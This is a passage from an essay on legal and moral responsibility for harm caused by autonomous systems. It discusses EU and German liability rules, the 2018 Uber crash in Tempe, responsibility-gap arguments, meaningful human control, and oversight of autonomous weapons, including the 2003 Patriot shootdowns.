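Victims often lack the evidence to prove a defect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. The Benavides case shows why such a rule could matter. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations.

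Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A delivery robot driving into a pedestrian on a clear afternoon is probably an obvious malfunction. A Level 2 car's failure to brake for a vehicle parked off the road may not be one if the car's designer never offered that ability. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

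Another presumption, which could matter most for learned systems, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the robot behaved normally until someone pushed it.

The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida law. If an operator is 67% at fault and the designer 33% at fault for an injury worth €1 million, the designer would pay €330,000 in Florida. Under the directive, the victim can claim the whole €1 million from the designer, who must then try to recover part of it from the operator. If the operator has no money, the designer bears the loss rather than the victim. If the careless operator is the person injured, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

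### Drivers, keepers and manufacturers in Germany

German road traffic law lets a victim sue the vehicle's keeper and driver as well as its manufacturer. The keeper, usually the owner, is strictly liable for injuries that occur in the operation of the vehicle, except in cases of force majeure. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Someone who switches on an automated driving function still counts as the driver while the car steers itself. The manufacturer may be liable under product liability law, or in negligence for poor design or for failing to monitor its products after sale.

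Suppose a Level 3 car hits and injures a cyclist. The cyclist can claim from the keeper's compulsory insurance without proving that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The driver avoids liability by showing that there was neither a takeover request nor an obvious sign of trouble. The car must record when it makes a takeover request and when control passes between it and the driver, and these records help to establish whether the driver is liable. After paying the cyclist, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

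This system separates compensating the victim from deciding who was to blame, so the cyclist need not wait years while experts dispute why a neural network failed unpredictably. To allow for serious accidents, the law raises the limit on the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million per accident when an automated driving function causes the harm.

But the cost of an accident may never reach the manufacturer. An insurer that has paid €3,000 for a dented door won't spend €20,000 on an expert report to prove a software defect. If a fleet causes 1,000 such accidents, keepers will pay €3 million through their premiums and the manufacturer may pay nothing, even though only it could fix the software. Insurers could solve this by pooling similar claims or agreeing on standard contributions with manufacturers.

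### Are autonomous systems like animals?

Lawyers sometimes compare autonomous systems with animals, which also act on their own in ways their keepers cannot fully predict. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous. A dog's owner was therefore not strictly liable for a bite if the dog had never shown aggression before. Similarly, Robot B's operator is not at fault for the first failure but should stop relying on the robot after three failures in one morning.

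English law now also covers animals that are dangerous only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three frightened horses broke out of their field at night and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The keepers had fenced the field properly, and nobody knew what had frightened the horses. The House of Lords still held the keepers liable, by three votes to two, because the keepers knew that horses bolt when they panic. Knowing this general tendency was enough, even though nobody could have predicted that night's escape.

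Other laws don't require the owner to have known that the animal was dangerous. Under Florida's dog-bite statute, owners are liable even if the dog has never been vicious before. The German Civil Code makes keepers strictly liable for most animals, while someone who contracts to supervise an animal can escape liability by proving that they took proper care. This would be a sensible way to divide liability between a deployer and an operator. The deployer, who chose to use the system and profits from it, would pay for harm caused by its unexpected behavior, and the operator would pay only for harm caused by their own carelessness.

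However, German law exempts keepers who took proper care from liability for domestic animals they keep for their work, such as a farmer's cows. Applied to robots, this exemption would excuse most companies that took proper care, and strict liability would fall mainly on private owners, who are less able to insure against the loss.

The comparison with dogs is much less useful for designers. A dog's owner usually knows its habits better than anyone, but a robot's designer may know far more about it than the people who use it. If 100 deployers each see Robot B fail once, they may all think it was an isolated accident, while the designer has seen 100 failures. An update can also change every copy overnight, whereas a dog's temperament rarely changes so suddenly. A rule based on known tendencies should therefore count what the designer has learned from every copy and require the designer to share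 it with deployers.

### When a supervisor had real control

The Product Liability Directive covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or lost opportunities, such as when a system wrongly rejects a loan application. People with those losses must usually prove that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. A deployer's failure to monitor a system as the instructions required would have been one such fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national fault law still decides most of these cases.

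Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares how Spanish and French law would treat a person who signs off an AI-assisted decision. As Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) explains, she argues that fault depends on whether the operator could really control the process, and whether they used that control. She proposes four conditions for effective control:

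- access to the relevant information
- a functional understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene.

Suppose a bank employee signs 60 loan rejections an hour. The employee sees only a final score, does not know what it measures, needs a manager's permission to disagree, and cannot recall letters that go out automatically. None of the four conditions holds, so the signature is poor evidence that the employee was at fault. McGee, by contrast, could have seen the junction, and he had a working brake and the freedom to use it. He lacked only an accurate understanding of Autopilot, so it is understandable that the jury gave him most of the fault but not all of it.

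Silva Urdaneta adds that poor oversight does not create liability unless it caused the harm. This is hard to prove when a careful reviewer might also have missed the mistake. One solution is to compensate the victim for the lost chance of avoiding the harm. If proper review would have had a 40% chance of preventing a €50,000 loss, a court could award €20,000.

Liability also does not pass automatically to the deployer or designer when the operator lacked control. A court must determine who controlled the conditions that mattered. In the bank's case, the designer may have chosen to display only a score, while the bank set the pace and required a manager's permission. Legal Theory Blog notes that she treats records of the process as evidence of who had control, not as a fifth condition of control. She also thinks that the AI Act's oversight duties can help a court decide what reasonable care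 required, but that breaching them does not by itself make anyone liable. On this view, a deployer might still be liable if it met every formal requirement but set a pace at which nobody could review anything.

### Who pays when a failure was predictable to some people and not others

The table below applies these rules to physical injuries where the operator had the time and means to act on whatever they could predict, and the designer could, at a reasonable cost, have reduced any danger it knew about. Deployers are generally liable for their employees' negligence as well as their own. In German road accidents, the keeper's insurer normally pays the victim first in all four cases.

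| Who could predict the failure | Example | Operator | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Robot A, after its designer has warned the operator about the marked crossing | At fault for not stopping it there | May share liability for not fixing the design, despite the warning |
| Only the designer | Robot A, if its designer keeps the test results private | Usually not at fault | Liable for the design or for failing to warn |
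| Only the operator | A robot that has begun to swerve that morning | At fault for continuing to use it | Not negligent unless it ignored reports or made reporting too difficult, but may be strictly liable for a defect |
| Neither | One of Robot B's ordinary failures | Not at fault for failing to stop it | Not negligent if it took reasonable care, but may be strictly liable for a defect unless nobody could have discovered it |

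## Blame for failures that nobody could foresee or stop

A court can make a company pay for harm without deciding that anyone behaved badly, but blame needs a stronger justification. Two arguments suggest that there is often nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm. The first is that the operator could not have stopped the failure, and the second is that the designer could not have predicted it. If both are right, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

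### The argument from inability

The argument for excusing the operator runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for failing to do something only if they could have done it.
2. People cannot reliably catch rare failures after a long period of passive watching.
3. A supervisor who misses a rare failure after such a period is therefore not to blame.

The first premise is hard to reject, since nobody blames a passenger in the back seat for failing to brake. The monitoring experiments support the second. But the conclusion does not follow, because being unable to do something reliably is different from being unable to do it at all. A basketball player who makes 80% of her free throws has only an 11% chance of making ten in a row, but she was able to make each one she missed.

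Her teammates still shouldn't blame her for a miss if she practises and tries. This suggests a better version of the argument, that people who make a reasonable effort are not to blame for the mistakes they still make. It excuses a supervisor who was watching the road and noticed a danger too late, but not one who wasn't watching, unless the job made watching impossible.

Htin describes a borderline case. In 2021, the automatic throttle of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned, and the pilots, used to a reliable system, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot switched off, they could not recover. Htin argues that pilots need to practise recognising particular symptoms, such as uneven engine thrust. An airline that never gives its crews that practice deserves much of the blame for a slow response.

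### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as its operator. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

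The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The lidar in the timeline measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar classifies her alternately as an unknown object and a vehicle | Still looking down |
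| 2.6 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Lidar classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; the car plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; the car registers an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | |
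| 0.02 | | Steers left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The car detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that the car would brake violently for dangers that did not exist. The system suppressed braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared, or too sudden a change in braking. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car slowed only gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact,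 and the brakes had taken hold at once, it would have hit the pedestrian at under 20 mph.

Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber's system disabled it while driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

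### What Uber could have foreseen

Uber knew that people jaywalked. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators encountered real ones during tests. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company was therefore relying on its operators to catch a failure that it had good reason to expect.

Uber then made its operators' job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both tasks to the driver. This let it put more cars on the road. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. It retrained half of them and dismissed the rest. NTSB investigators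 found no evidence that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

If two operators each looked away a third of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away at once only about 11% of the time. In practice, each might rely on the other to watch the road, but each would also find it harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

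### What the operator could have done

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Records show that her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. Checking work messages might be a more sympathetic reason for looking down, but she still wasn't watching the road.

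According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when the car gives no warning. It isn't, but an operator who was already watching would not have needed to respond instantly. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after an alert, but in the crash the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

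The argument from inability fits her case badly. She had been supervising for only 19 minutes since that earlier takeover. Htin attributes her behaviour to the vigilance decrement and the search for stimulation that comes with it. But she began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that trip cannot explain it. Boredom on earlier trips might, since she had supervised the same route 73 times. This makes the temptation easier to understand, but people can resist starting a television show in a way that they cannot resist a gradual loss of attention.

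Vasquez's case also shows why someone who can't prevent a harm at the last moment may still be to blame for it. By the time she looked up, she had about one second left and could no longer avoid the crash. She is to blame for having looked away, just as a drunk driver who can't brake in time is to blame for having driven drunk.

Some critics would blame her for accepting a job that nobody can do well. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) covers negligent undertaking, a form of fault in German criminal law that applies to people who take on tasks they should know are beyond them. But operators seldom know the research on vigilance, and an employer who offers three weeks of training and a steady job implies that the work is possible. The critics' argument is stronger against the company, which chose the arrangement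 and could have asked an expert whether it would work.

### The prosecution

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber criminally. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, and that an accident had been only a matter of time.

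Both were right, because one party's blame doesn't reduce the other's. In a claim for compensation, by contrast, each extra percentage point of fault assigned to one side reduces the other's share. If two people carelessly leave a gate open, each can deserve as much blame as if they had been alone. Neither Uber nor Vasquez can therefore use the other's failures as an excuse.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency. They also included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign blame, so its finding on probable cause does not mean that Vasquez was the most to blame. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered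 how much anyone could have expected of her.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest person is blamed for an accident although they had little control over the automated system. That person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Accounts of the accident focused on the operators' mistakes, but the control room displays did not show them everything that was happening in the plant.

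The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could see the road and had working brakes. But the criminal case singled her out, which was unfair mainly because so little happened to anyone else. The company that suppressed the braking, switched off the backup and removed the second operator faced no charges, although it settled with Herzberg's family and lost permission to test in Arizona.

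Htin gives a purer example: social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A worker who cannot tell which cases the software gets wrong will sometimes be blamed whatever they do, and extra care will not help much.

Htin extends this worry to the law, arguing that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is effectively requiring them to breach their duty. This would be true of a law that required operators to catch every failure, but a person can fulfil a duty to make a reasonable effort and still miss something. The EU AI Act's oversight rules also place most of their demands on designers and deployers. Htin's argument is stronger against the rules for Level 2 cars, which require drivers to watch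 constantly even though their attention will predictably lapse.

Monitoring the driver helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. UN Regulation 171 lets a car wait five seconds before it warns a driver who has looked away. That warning would have reached Vasquez about one second before impact. An earlier warning would also have interrupted her 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes before the crash, which might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

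Chesterman (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* that a backup driver satisfies the "legal fiction" that somebody is driving, but that people whose hands are off the wheel are unlikely to stay attentive enough to do the job. He considers the Uber car Level 2 in theory, but says its driver behaved as if it were Level 3. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal classifies the car as Level 3, but Uber told its operators to watch constantly, which gave them a Level 2 driver's duty either way.

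For similar reasons, Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, call permanent human oversight a "crude fix". They point out that it often cancels the benefit of automating a task. They would train and license users, and require tests showing that people can regain control after a takeover request. Companies could meet this testing requirement, which would replace an impossible demand on individuals. If only 70% of test drivers regain control in time, for example, the designer knows before the first sale that the system can't rely on drivers to take over.

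### The responsibility gap

The argument for excusing the designer comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it behaves as the manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator lacks control and responsibility passes to the manufacturer. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that machines that learn break this arrangement. His argument has four steps:

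1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict its behaviour.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible.

*The responsibility gap* argues that it is unrealistic to give up machines whose failures nobody can foresee or stop, so society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

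The third step is true of many individual acts but much less true of kinds of failure. Robot B's designer knows roughly how often it will fail, even though nobody can say where it will fail next. In Tempe, it was easy to predict that the car would change some of its classifications, though it might have been hard to predict that it would keep reclassifying Herzberg. Uber's programmers also wrote the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions each time its classification changed. This well-known pedestrian death is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap.

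The second step is wrong, because people can control things they can't predict. A zookeeper doesn't know when a tiger will attack, but can keep it behind a fence. Robot B's designer can limit it to walking pace and fit soft bumpers, so that most of its failures do little harm. The designer of a continuously learning system can test each change before it takes effect. Someone who knows a machine is unpredictable has more reason to take such precautions, and is at fault for leaving out the reasonable ones.

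This reply can be taken too far. All drivers know they might hurt somebody, but nobody thinks this alone makes them to blame for every accident. Giannini and Kwik call this the problem of generic risk. A critic who blames a designer should be able to name something the designer ought to have done differently. This is easy in Uber's case, because the company could have kept the pedestrian's earlier tracked positions, left Volvo's automatic braking on or kept the second operator.

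The first step may be right about blame, but Matthias's conclusion also covers legal liability, and strict liability does not depend on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

It is still true, more narrowly, that foreseeable deaths are sometimes no individual's fault. Suppose that a fleet of driverless cars causes 40 deaths a year, where human drivers would have caused 100, and that no affordable precaution would reduce the number further. The designer can foresee about 40 deaths but did nothing wrong by releasing the cars, and no individual is to blame for any of them. Kızılırmak examines a doctrine in German criminal law, permissible risk, that could have this result when a risky activity has large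 benefits for society. Nobody is to blame here because the benefits were judged to be worth the risk, and it would be strange to invent a culprit to avoid that result. But people should be able to challenge that judgment, especially those who bear the risk.

### Can programmers be criminals?

Criminal liability requires more than showing that a company could have done better. Under the US Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a reckless person knows about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. If an engineer at a car company reads a report that the software loses track of people who cross between junctions, and releases it anyway, the engineer may be reckless. An engineer who should have tested for the problem but didn't may be negligent.

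Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, observes that people tend to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible and overlook the vehicles' programmers. She accepts that proving a programmer caused a crash can be difficult, because a long time and many other people separate the code from the harm. Her test is whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether guarding against it was part of the programmer's job.

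Uber's treatment of pedestrians may well meet this test. The company knew that people crossed in the wrong place, and predicting their paths was one of the software's main functions. The operator's lapse, which came between the code and the death, was also foreseeable. It is harder to find an individual to charge. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, and the programmer who wrote one rule may have relied on colleagues to test it and on operators to catch its mistakes. Giannini and Kwik list this problem of many hands among the reasons why it may be impossible to identify anyone as criminally negligent. Managers who decided how to combine these safeguards are often better candidates for charges than any programmer.

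Bo thinks programmers have less control over mistakes in training data. She argues that if someone labels a picture of a cyclist as a motorcycle and the system later misjudges a cyclist, the programmer probably could not have foreseen the crash. This is true of any one picture, but people who label thousands of pictures will get some wrong. A programmer can check a random sample, and if 300 labels are all correct, the error rate is probably below 1%. Skipping this check could be careless, though rarely careless enough for a criminal conviction.

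### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have also tried to prevent responsibility gaps by saying what kind of control people must keep. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of meaningful human control in 2018. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain its two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different, the system would behave differently.
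- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to slow down wherever they cross, but the car's response depended on whether they used a crosswalk and whether the software kept classifying them the same way. The tracing condition is harder to judge. Uber's engineers knew how the software worked, and the NTSB found that a lack of knowledge about the system had not contributed to Vasquez's failure. But Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who was responsible for safety, had no experience in safety management. Several people understood parts of the arrangement, but it's unclear whether anyone understood how badly the parts worked together.

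This account does not require someone to watch the machine. A driverless car that slows for pedestrians wherever they cross, and whose designer understands its limits, could meet both conditions with nobody at the wheel, while a car with a stop button and an inattentive operator could fail them. The account is therefore more useful than rules that only require a person to be present.

Tracking also covers more than immediate reasons. Baum and colleagues describe a car that brakes and merges correctly but does not respond to its driver's broader aim of arriving safely rather than quickly. They acknowledge that the original account does not specify whose reasons should count. A passenger may want to hurry while a pedestrian wants the car to slow down. Measuring the car's responsiveness cannot settle whose reasons should take priority, so someone has to decide that before testing it.

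### Clear responsibility and explainable decisions

Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers of human oversight cannot avoid a trade-off between making a system easy to explain and making it clear who is responsible. A system that often requires human input must present more of its intermediate steps in a form that people can understand. But the result then depends on both human and machine decisions, which can be hard to separate.

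Suppose a doctor and an AI system plan a patient's treatment together through 20 yes-or-no questions. There are about a million possible sequences of answers, compared with two if the doctor only approves or rejects a finished plan. If the longer process produces a bad plan, it may be impossible to identify a single wrong answer. If the doctor approves a finished plan, everyone knows who approved it, but the doctor may have little idea how the system reached it.

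The problem is real, but calling it unavoidable goes too far, because a record of the 20 questions and answers would often show where the plan went wrong and who could have known. Chiodo and colleagues also treat predicting what a system will do as equivalent to explaining what it did, but one can be possible without the other, as with the robot that mistook an apple for a person.

The trade-off also concerns how clearly responsibility is assigned, and a clear assignment can still be unfair. A hospital can make responsibility perfectly clear by having a doctor sign every plan, even if the doctor has only 30 seconds to read it. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats in this way, because people can't control many of the failures of such arrangements. A doctor who understands the plan and shares responsibility for it will usually serve patients better than one who signs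 whatever appears on the screen.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Even when nobody is to blame and an insurer has compensated the victim, she may still want an explanation. A pedestrian whom Robot B injures, for example, might ask why a company sent out a machine that it knew would fail once in 1,000 trips.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability fits this situation. In the version that he and his co-authors develop for users of AI agents, a person can owe others an explanation for harm even without being at fault. They owe it because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues describe this responsibility as giving reasons to particular people, which distinguishes it from punishment and paying damages.

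The same reasoning applies to the company that runs Robot B. It should be able to tell the injured pedestrian what it knew about the failure rate, which precautions it considered, why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable and what it will change. If it has no good answers, it may turn out to have been at fault after all. Strict answerability therefore gives companies a reason to think about these questions before an accident, when they can still act on the answers.

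One objection is that luck decides which companies must explain themselves. Two companies may take identical precautions, but only the one whose robot hits somebody owes a victim an explanation. This objection would be serious if the company were punished, but it is much weaker when the company only has to explain what happened, which an innocent company can do easily. Companies might also send a prepared apology instead of a real explanation. To prevent this, an independent investigator could check the explanation against the company's records, as the NTSB did when it compared Vasquez's account with the data from her tablet.

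The duty to answer should also depend on how much opportunity each person had to prevent the failure. The designer chose how the robot moves, and the deployer decided where to send it and how many robots one operator would supervise. An operator who was watching carefully but had no time to stop the robot can describe what happened, but should not have to justify other people's decisions.

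## Weapons that select and attack targets

Predictability helps to decide how closely people must supervise cars and delivery robots. Many governments and lawyers argue that it also decides whether anyone may use an autonomous weapon at all. The law of war requires people planning an attack to weigh the harm it may do to civilians, which they can't do without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

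### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that parts of it restate customary law that binds every state.

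Under Article 57(2)(b), these duties continue after the decision to attack. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose planners have approved the bombing of a bridge, and the pilot arrives to find a line of buses crossing it. She must hold off if the expected civilian harm would now be excessive.

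Like the German driver's duty to take over in obvious circumstances, this duty depends on a visible sign and someone able to see it. The pilot can see the buses before releasing the bomb, but an autonomous weapon may choose its target an hour after the last human decision, with nobody watching.

### After the last human decision

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and a commander who arranges not to find out what a weapon is doing can hardly claim to have taken that care. A literal reading of the duty to cancel an attack would undercut this requirement. Nothing can become apparent to a person who isn't watching, so commanders could avoid the duty by not looking.

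The law can't require attackers to be able to recall every weapon, though. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two, at a place the gunners chose. If civilians have a 1% chance of entering the target area in any given minute, the chance that they arrive is 1% during a one-minute flight, 45% during a one-hour search by an autonomous drone, and 97% during a six-hour search.

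The gunners can therefore usually predict what the shell will hit from what they know when they fire, while the people who launch the drone know much less about what it will find. If they can't cancel the attack later, the duty to choose suitable weapons and methods should require them to do more before launch. They could keep a camera and a radio link, shorten the search, or send the drone only where civilians cannot go.

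A designer could also program the drone to break off its attack when it detects, say, a hospital's emblem. This would cover some cases, but whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the military advantage, which can change because of events the drone cannot sense. If the enemy retreats by another road, destroying the bridge may achieve nothing, and a previously lawful attack may become unlawful. Somebody has to know about such changes and be able to call off the attack.

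### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on those that target people, and limits on what the rest may target and on where and for how long armed forces may use them.

The first ban builds on Protocol I, which already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports putting that rule into practice by banning the use of autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. On this view, adding a supervisor does not make an unpredictable weapon lawful unless the supervisor can limit what it does.

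According to the ICRC, a person supervising an autonomous weapon needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of intervening. An operator who watches a drone's video for an hour has the awareness and the time, but loses the means of intervening if the enemy jams the radio link. An operator who supervises 50 drones may have a working link to each but not know which one is about to attack a bus.

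The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its working paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian use. A warship will almost certainly still be a warship in six hours, so the attacker is less likely to need to cancel because the target's status has changed. A soldier, by contrast, can surrender or suffer a disabling wound in seconds, after which the law protects him. The restriction makes the target more predictable without requiring a more capable weapon. It does less to make the surroundings predictable, because a tank can drive into a crowded street.

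### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding which weapon to use, where and for how long.

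The directive also sets requirements to make that earlier judgment reliable. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

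This approach can work well when the limits are tight. Suppose a weapon attacks only ships that emit a particular naval radar signal, within a ten-kilometre square of open sea, for half an hour. A commander with good information about the area can predict that it will hit an enemy warship, even though nobody knows which one. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the US also argues that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

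The argument from testing is weaker, because test results hold only for conditions like those in the trials. An enemy will try to create different conditions, for instance by fitting a military transmitter to a fishing boat. Limits on place and time still help, because they reduce the number of boats within reach. The word "appropriate" also leaves the department to decide how much judgment is enough. The US and the ICRC both rely on limits, and differ mainly over whether unpredictability should disqualify a weapon outright and whether a treaty should include that rule.

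### The Patriot batteries in 2003

A Patriot battery is a US air-defence unit whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado's flight path fitted the programmed criteria, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than conditions in Iraq required.

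The crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was coming for them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

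Of the ICRC's three conditions, the crew had a means of intervening, because they could choose not to fire, and a little time, about a minute. They lacked awareness, because the only evidence against the system's answer was on screens they didn't have. Without that evidence, the minute and the power to refuse were of little use to them, and waiting could have killed them if the system was right.

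On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a command post saw what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" while the crew kept watching. The officer meant to decide later whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without another human decision.

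These failures were much more predictable to the army than to the crews. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that 41,000 coalition sorties and some 60 batteries had created millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. With three million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce three errors. Real targets were rare by comparison. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. A crew that knew this figure would have had good reason to hesitate before trusting the classification, but nobody could have calculated it until afterwards.

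The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. Article 57 did not cover these aircrew because it protects civilians, but operators who can't tell an allied aircraft from a missile may not recognise an airliner either.

### What a commander must foresee

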